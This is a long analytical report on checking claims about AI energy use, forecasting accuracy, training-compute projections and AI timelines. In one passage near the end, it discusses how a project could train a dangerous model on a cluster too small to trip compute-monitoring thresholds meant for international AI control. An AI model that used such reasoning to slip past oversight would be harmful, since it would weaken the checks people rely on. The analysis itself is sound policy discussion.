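The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025. Simple chat was therefore about 0.03% of the total. The IEA estimates that even using AI to answer every conventional web search would take less than 4 TWh. Most of the electricity goes to other uses, such as ordinary cloud computing, training models, and heavier AI tasks. In one of Bahi's illustrations, a billion people each give agents ten tasks a day, which uses 550 TWh a year, about as much as all data centers are expected to use in 2026.

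Efficiency gains haven't reduced AI's total electricity use. The IEA says energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold that year and the mix of tasks stayed the same, the number of tasks must have risen about 15-fold.

1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15

Active users only tripled, so each person must have been using AI far more or giving it heavier tasks, or more of the electricity must have gone to training.

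The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centers used about 1.7% of it. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency's latest projection, from November 2026, is for data centers' use to double to about 1,000 TWh by 2030. This projection is based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Another five years of growth at 2025's rate of 17% would bring the total to about 1,060 TWh, which is close to the projection. The 70% rise in emissions in Kitson's title is also consistent with the projection, provided that each kilowatt-hour becomes about 15% cleaner.

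Other forecasts are much higher. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Running constantly, they would use

100 GW × 8,760 hours = 876 TWh a year

That is nearly the IEA's figure for all data centers in the world. Data centers don't always run at full power, but even at an average of 60% they would use more than half of the IEA's figure. The two forecasts probably can't both be right. The IEA expects shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections to slow construction, while Ostrovsky extends a trend in which demand doubles every year. The same shortages could also limit the size of training runs.

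Forecasts of this kind have failed badly before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reworked the 8% estimate and got about 1%. In 2023, data centers used 4.4% of US electricity, by a government-funded estimate that Bahi cites. That figure leaves out the home and office computers that Huber and Mills had counted, but adding them would not bring it near half. The same estimate projects that data centers will use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. The 1999 failure is therefore a reason to check the inputs to today's forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are too high.

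National and global shares also don't show what happens near a data center. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed gas turbines for a data center there. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale electricity prices rose by 76% in a year. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers, though some observers blame flawed demand forecasts instead. Danelski reports on research led by Ren, which estimates that the water infrastructure data centers will need would cost $10 billion to $58 billion. In Chile, the water system that serves some 650,000 people in Cerrillos and neighboring areas sold about 54 billion liters in 2019. Google's permitted maximum would have been about a tenth of that volume, and 20% of the permit would have been about 2% of it.

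## How well do skilled forecasters judge what is plausible in AI?

Claims about what AI will be able to do in three years can't be checked against a measurement today, as claims about a data center's water use can, and physical bounds rarely help. A checker usually has to rely on somebody's judgment of what is plausible. The best evidence on whose judgment is good comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for many events and the organizers score the forecasts afterwards.

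### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Each year the teams forecast the answers to 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them in teams. About 70% of them kept that status the next year, so most of their success wasn't luck.

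The project also ran an experiment on training, which Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe in *Developing expert political judgment*. They randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to a training module that took less than an hour. The trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years. Chang and colleagues put the gain at 6 to 11%, though their results for the second year show 12%.

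Their scores run from 0 to 2, double the scale used so far, because they add the squared errors for an event and for its opposite. In the first year, the average was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.42 by always saying 70% and about 0.38 by always saying 75%.

2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42; 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.38

That is a good result for an hour of training, although part of it came from extra effort. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.3 forecasts per question, including updates, compared with 1.9 in the control group, and people who updated more often scored better. The comparison leaves out anyone who tried 30 questions or fewer in a year, so it doesn't show how the training affects people who lose interest.

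Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* ends with advice that includes breaking hard problems into tractable parts, or "Fermi-izing" them. The tournament's training experiment didn't test this advice. The later training modules taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, none of which tells forecasters to split a question into parts. Six are about reasoning: use comparison classes, hunt for the right information, update when appropriate, use mathematical models, hold post-mortems and choose questions carefully. The other four are about politics, such as knowing the main players and the norms of institutions.

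Using comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes, had the clearest link with accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used. The average score (lower is better) was 0.17 when they ticked comparison classes, 0.37 when they ticked nothing, and 0.49 in the control group. But the forecasters chose when to tick the box, and may have done so mostly on questions with plenty of precedents, which are probably easier. Chang and colleagues describe these scores as adjusted for difficulty, but they look unadjusted, because adjusted scores should average about zero and every category is well above that.

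The randomized part of the study gives no special support to comparison classes either. In the first year, scores improved by 10% in the group that learned about comparison classes, base rates and averaging, and by 11% in the group that learned to imagine best and worst cases and to question assumptions.

### Do subquestions improve a forecast?

The few older studies that compared split forecasts with direct ones mostly asked people to forecast a series of figures, such as monthly sales, which they split into a trend, seasonal swings and noise. That task is very different from judging whether a treaty will pass. Recent tests use AI systems as the forecasters because researchers can ask them the same question in two ways without the first answer affecting the second.

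The most favorable result comes from the company FutureSearch. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of their system on 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases, hurricanes and diplomacy. One version researched each question and gave a probability. The other also wrote three to five subquestions, researched and forecast each one, and used the results in its final answer. With subquestions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 on the usual scale. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions at random 10,000 times, the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples.

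That is moderately good evidence that the second version was better, but weaker evidence that splitting the question was the reason. The subquestions led the system to do more research, and it did that research two days later, when more news was available. The system also never multiplied probabilities, so the test provides no evidence about chains of steps like Carlsmith's.

The same paper separates two parts of the Brier score. *Calibration* error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while *refinement*, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't, fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The subquestions therefore brought the system's probabilities closer to how often events happened, but didn't help it tell which events would happen.

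Just telling a model to split a question into parts doesn't seem to improve its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions. Compared with a plain request, asking the model to decompose the event made the Brier score 0.007 worse, and asking for a Fermi estimate made it 0.008 worse. Both differences could easily be noise. Two prompts about base rates improved the score by 0.011 and 0.014, but these gains were statistically significant only in a simple analysis, not in the main one.

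In a second experiment, models were given a prompt written by superforecasters. They had to list two or three related statements, then estimate the odds of the outcome if each statement was true. Their forecasts got significantly worse, by 0.023. Of these tests, this one is the closest to estimating the conditional probabilities that multiplying steps requires. But the models date from 2024, answered without doing research, and scored about 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. People or newer models might do better with the same instructions.

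### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds, but the two groups ended far apart. In the tournament's 2023 report, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

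By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The AI results stand out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong…*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
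| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast can be reasonable even if it gave a low probability to the exact outcome. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over ten ranges of scores will give 10% to whichever one happens. But these forecasters underestimated progress each time.

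Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH, one of the same benchmarks, in a 2021 contest sponsored by Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley. Their median forecast for the best score a year ahead was about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. That result came out in June 2022, the month the persuasion tournament began, so the tournament's participants could have known about the miss.

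Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, which is 32 and 60 times the actual 0.01 million. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that forecasters always underestimate technology would have made them worse.

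Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual didn't beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a single person's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Tetlock had seen something similar in a smaller tournament from 1987 to 2003, where, according to Kokotajlo, simple extrapolation beat all the human experts.

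### Why base rates worked elsewhere and failed on AI

Most forecasting questions ask whether something will change soon, and usually it doesn't. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues' system generated, 71% resolved "no". Questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". A forecaster who knows this will do well on them without knowing much about the institution. Many questions in the persuasion tournament were similar, since they asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

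The same habit fails with AI in mathematics, for example. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by early 2026 mathematicians had solved one.

1 problem ÷ 26 years ≈ 4% a year

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, had asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters a version of this question (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). That implies a similar rate of about 6% a year, assuming the chance is the same in each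 of the 15 years.

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, who had been working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. The forecasters may not have reasoned from the 4%, but anyone who did would have calculated correctly from the wrong reference class, the record of people working without such tools.

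Forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median answer of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof by a person working with Claude wouldn't count.

Extending a trend also uses a base rate, but it uses the rate at which something has been changing, while the no-change rule uses its current level. The two rules give nearly the same answer for slow-moving quantities but differ greatly for AI benchmarks, where the current level is clearly the wrong one to use. One-year forecasts for fast-moving benchmarks were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of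 very hard problems, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Extrapolation can also fail if the trend speeds up. Planned Obsolescence's mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year already looked too conservative by early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work almost everywhere else break down, though some of the experts he spoke to disagree that there is a problem.

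### What 38 questions can show

Thirty-eight questions are too few to rank forecasters reliably. Suppose a set of independent events each have a 70% chance, and one person says 70% for all of them while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.01 on average, but on any single question it will be either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. It takes about 340 questions for the average advantage to be twice its standard error. With 38, the second forecaster would have the better score nearly one time in four.

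There are even fewer AI questions. If the four results in the table were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities for them to compare how well the groups predicted the results.

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

That would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended mostly on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Each row on its own favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. This is a reason to give their views on the speed of AI progress somewhat more weight, but it isn't strong evidence that they understand AI better in general.

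These scores are even harder to apply to estimates of extinction risk. The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. But the participants may have been too similar for a correlation to show up. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and much of that could be luck. So the scores are no reason to prefer 0.38% over 3%, but they also don't show that accuracy is irrelevant to such estimates.

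The misses on AI progress have some bearing on risk, because people's estimates of the danger depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. The panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, asked about both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. Someone who accepts both numbers and switches from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress would therefore raise their estimate fivefold. The Institute's headline uses the same factor, but for a catastrophe by 2030 the medians are 0.08% and 1%, about a twelvefold difference.

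A large number of resolved questions doesn't remove the problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good overall record is therefore only weak support for a forecast in an unusual field.

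### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make these forecasts themselves. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that superforecasters still had a modest lead in October 2025 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human mark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

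Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. This tie came sooner than even the most optimistic group's forecast would have suggested.

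However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer different questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked mostly alone and with little updating, although much of their accuracy comes from teamwork and updating. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection fits the tournament results, in which teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

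A second objection is that the systems may be copying the market price, which ForecastBench shows them for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that as of August 11, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. Systems may therefore be able to match the superforecasters on these questions by doing little more than repeating the market price, which isn't possible for claims that nobody is betting on.

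Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which ten professional forecasters compete against bots every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. These results suggest that the best systems are about as good as the best people on short-range questions about news and data.

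For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems a longer-range question, whether a new project would help to halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the first system explained its answer as a chain of requirements that must all be met. If the others reasoned the same way, all three could share the errors that come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

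AI systems also seem to misjudge AI progress as people do, since the 5% forecast on the Millennium problems came from top AI forecasters as well as human ones. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the models had improved but were probably still behind superforecasters. In September 2026 the Institute nevertheless launched a dashboard, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), that shows an ensemble of models' estimates of the chance of catastrophes. Those estimates depend on forecasts of how fast AI will improve and on conditional forecasts of what would happen if it did, the two kinds of question on which the models' record is weakest.

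## How well do the checks work on projections of AI compute?

Claims about compute are easier to check than claims about what AI will be able to do, because every calculation runs on chips that somebody has to buy, house and power. The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers.

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Speed is the most floating-point operations (FLOP) a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the share of that maximum it reaches in practice. Anyone who knows the number of chips can also estimate the run's cost and power draw.

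In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* used this method on well-known AI systems. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that drew attention to neural networks, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization.

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.33 × 475,000 seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI also counted the operations directly. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, at about 4.5 billion operations per image, which again comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. For four other systems where OpenAI shows both calculations, the results differ by at most a factor of 1.4. The two methods share almost no inputs, so their agreement is good evidence that the totals are within the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI was aiming for.

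### A training run in 2026

Developers now publish much less, so outsiders have to guess some of the factors. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement and adds that the total includes the later stages of training. In the replies, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that a model in the Claude Opus 4 series took about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of compute. Large runs usually last three to four months, according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. With 100 days and OpenAI's old figure for utilization, the total is

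25,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If each chip draws up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the building's power use, the run would draw up to about 38 megawatts. Assuming a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be $120 million.

The result is below Anthropic's ceiling, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because Nesov halved an earlier guess of 50,000 chips after reading the statement. That earlier guess came to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four times the figure above. A factor of two in that gap comes from a change of units. Nesov had been counting operations on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 does twice as fast as the 16-bit operations counted here. Anthropic didn't specify which kind it meant, so anyone comparing its ceiling with another company's total could be wrong by a factor of two for this reason alone.

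### The trend that had to break

The largest system in OpenAI's analysis was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017 that used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Nine more years at that rate, to the end of 2026, would be nearly 32 doublings.

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(108 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 5 × 10³² FLOP

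The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extended trend is a million times higher. Even if some company has secretly done a run ten times the size of Grok 4's, the trend is still too high by a factor of 100,000.

The compute identity shows why nobody could have kept to the projection. One H100 performs about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days at 33% utilization, so the run would need about 190 billion of them, or more than 20 for every person on Earth. They would draw almost 90 times the world's average electricity supply, and chips ten times as efficient would still draw almost nine times the supply.

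Readers could have found the problem in 2018 from OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". That budget was 200,000 times the cost of $5 million in hardware, but 200,000 is less than 18 doublings, which take five years at 3.4 months each. Even if hardware halved in price every two years, the hardware for the largest run would have cost the whole budget by early 2024, and more than the yearly output of the United States, about $30 trillion, in 2025. OpenAI did write that cost would eventually limit the trend, and forecast only that it might go on for "several more years".

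In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that growth at the 2018 rate couldn't last long, partly because training is expensive and AI chips are in limited supply. They thought the slowdown might already have begun, and by their own numbers it had. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which was only twice AlphaGo Zero's total. Two years of growth at the 2018 rate would have multiplied the total by more than 130.

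The bound correctly implied that the trend would break, but it was a poor guide to how fast compute would grow afterward. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Grok 4 was trained with roughly 1,700 times as much compute as that 2020 model. Taking "slowdown" to mean that training runs would stay near their 2020 size would have produced a much worse forecast than assuming growth at half the old rate.

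The break may also have been less dramatic than it looks. Grok 4 used a billion times as much compute as AlexNet, which came out almost 13 years earlier.

(10⁹)^(1 ÷ 12.8) ≈ 5 times a year

That is the same rate Epoch AI measures for the period since 2020. AlphaGo Zero is about 80 times above a line through those two systems, so part of the 2018 trend's steepness seems to come from ending the series on an unusually large run. This comparison uses only two endpoints, while OpenAI fitted many systems, but it is still a reason to recompute a growth rate without its last point before extending it. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" a month after OpenAI published the trend, and described the 300,000-fold increase as taking six years. Spread over a full six years, the increase gives a doubling time of four months instead of 3.4, which alone would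 lower the projection for the end of 2026 about 25-fold.

### How large could a run be by 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) estimated how large a training run each resource would allow, rather than relying on a single ceiling. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, as large a jump from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Power would run short first, followed by the capacity to make chips. Delays in passing data between chips matter less, because they would only stop runs between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times higher.

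A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. Training runs would reach that size in early 2029, 3.7 years after Grok 4, if compute grows fivefold a year, and in late 2029 if it grows fourfold. The projected run size is therefore roughly consistent with the measured trend.

The resources are a stiffer test. With H100s running for 100 days, the identity gives

2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 2.8 × 10²¹ ≈ 71 million chips

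These H100s would draw about 106 gigawatts, slightly more than the 100 gigawatts that Ostrovsky's trend gives for all AI data centers in the United States at the end of the decade. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $340 billion. A run of this size is infeasible with H100s, but a run in 2030 would use newer chips. If those chips do four times as much computation per watt and per dollar, the power falls to 27 gigawatts and the cost to $85 billion. Tripling the length of the run as well would cut the power to 9 gigawatts but leave the cost unchanged, because a third as many chips would run for three times as long.

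Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of all US AI data centers at about 5 gigawatts, divided about equally between training, experiments and serving users. One run at 9 gigawatts would need almost twice that total, and more than five times the share used for training. This supports Epoch AI's view that power is the tightest limit. The assumption of a longer run is also in doubt. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that runs may stop getting longer after 2027. Developers would then have to get the extra compute from more chips, which need more power.

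Chip supply looks easier. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, a type of AI chip Google uses, double the quarter before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Broadcom's shipments grew at that rate, they alone would equal 125 million H100s a year by late 2029.

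2 million × 4 quarters × 2.5³ = 125 million

One run would still have to share those chips with every other use, and the 2.5-fold rate is already lower than it was during a surge in 2023.

Projections can also be checked against the world's total compute, which no single training run can exceed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. The compute used by the largest runs grows fivefold a year, so the largest run's share of capacity has to rise by half each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes. If its largest run took a third of that, or at most 5%, the share would reach 100% after about seven years. The two growth rates therefore can't both continue into the mid-2030s, but they don't conflict before 2030.

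Projections differ more for the end of the decade than for the next two years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up, concludes that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue on trend until 2030, and names investor sentiment, regulation and supply bottlenecks as the most likely causes of a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* instead projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around when developers run out of natural text to train on. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 is possible under the first projection but unlikely under the second. Evidence from 2026 can't show which is right, since neither projects a slowdown that early.

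### Two disputed inputs

Compute projections often go into larger models, where an error in one input can be hard to notice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives two examples in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, had estimated how much compute it would take to run transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the response, the median estimate was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. He thought this was "way off" and said so, and he describes the exchange that followed as productive.

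Sanders's figure is easier to judge as chip time. GPT-4 reportedly uses about 280 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 5.6 × 10¹¹ operations. If the figure refers to compute per token, an H100 at full speed would need between 16 hours and 65 days to produce a single token.

10⁸ × 5.6 × 10¹¹ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 57,000 seconds ≈ 16 hours

A system could use that much if it did a great deal of hidden work for each word, though it sounds absurd. Newer coding agents give a better reason to doubt the compute estimate. By Bahi's estimates, a coding agent's task uses about 440 times the energy of a short chat answer, which is less than three orders of magnitude more, and such agents already finish software work that takes people a day. They aren't transformative AI by this definition, so they don't refute the compute estimate, but anyone defending it has to explain what the remaining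 five to seven orders of magnitude would be for.

The second example is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which estimates how quickly AI would go from automating some work to automating nearly all of it. According to the response, some key parameters seem to have been off by a lot, and correcting them moves the model's median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about ten million in ten years. The parameters need not have been off by that much, because the model also assumes that AI software improves, but the comparison shows how large an input error can be while the result, here 2040, still looks reasonable.

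Both examples come from the paper's account of other people's work. The paper cites them to show that large revisions are normal in this field, and both corrections point toward the earlier dates it favors. The examples are good evidence that input errors of this size occur, but weak evidence about the right values.

### Compute is only an input

A developer can train a much better model with the same compute, so a correct projection of compute can still mislead about how good models will be. One example comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity* expresses the loss as roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

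*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports perplexity measurements for the company's models and proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the research group METR, plots 13 models tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

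More chips alone could hardly explain this speedup. If OpenAI had been increasing its compute fivefold a year before February, it would then have needed to increase it about 90,000-fold a year to make the loss fall 7.1 times as fast. This estimate generously assumes that every fivefold increase lowers the loss by the same amount, whereas under standard scaling laws each further increase helps less.

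5^7.1 ≈ 92,000

But that assumption about the earlier years is probably wrong. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so in early 2026 it could apply at once all the research and unused computing capacity it had accumulated. That would explain why the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. If progress was only delayed in those years, the sensible baseline is the average over the whole period, about 0.047 a year, and the recent rate is a bit more than three times that.

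(3.25 years × 0.022 + 0.75 years × 0.156) ÷ 4 years ≈ 0.047

Data from a second company could help distinguish a general acceleration from OpenAI catching up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. A Chinese news report on it, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes a large drop for an unreleased model from November. This is some evidence that more than OpenAI's recovery is involved, though it comes from only one model. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports problems with the measurements: OpenAI's test sample is small, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and models that split text into different tokens can get different scores.

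Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan stresses that it doesn't depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The record on the index in November 2026 was 174, by Claude Fable 5.2.

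A check based on compute would have wrongly rejected Anthropic's disclosure that models pushing the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth after Grok 4 would put the largest run of 2026 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 25 times higher. Someone who assumed that a frontier model must be near that figure would have dismissed the disclosure as a misprint. The trend describes the largest runs, and the best models don't have to come from them.

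This matters for proposals to control AI by monitoring large chip clusters. backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements of this kind, because a project might train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to be watching. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, needed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that new training methods have since made each operation about three times as effective. By his numbers, a developer with those methods could match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a monitoring threshold set just below the original run would miss it.

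## How well do the checks work on AI timelines?

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability needs both a projection of compute and an estimate of how much compute that ability takes. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her estimate on biology. Her draft report estimated how much computation had gone into producing human intelligence, then projected when somebody could afford that much to train transformative AI.

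### Biological anchors

The smallest of Cotra's "anchors" was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest was the computation that all our ancestors' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The evolution anchor is an upper bound because a developer with that much compute should be able to find human-level intelligence by blind trial and error, as evolution did. The bound is soft because the total leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and environments.

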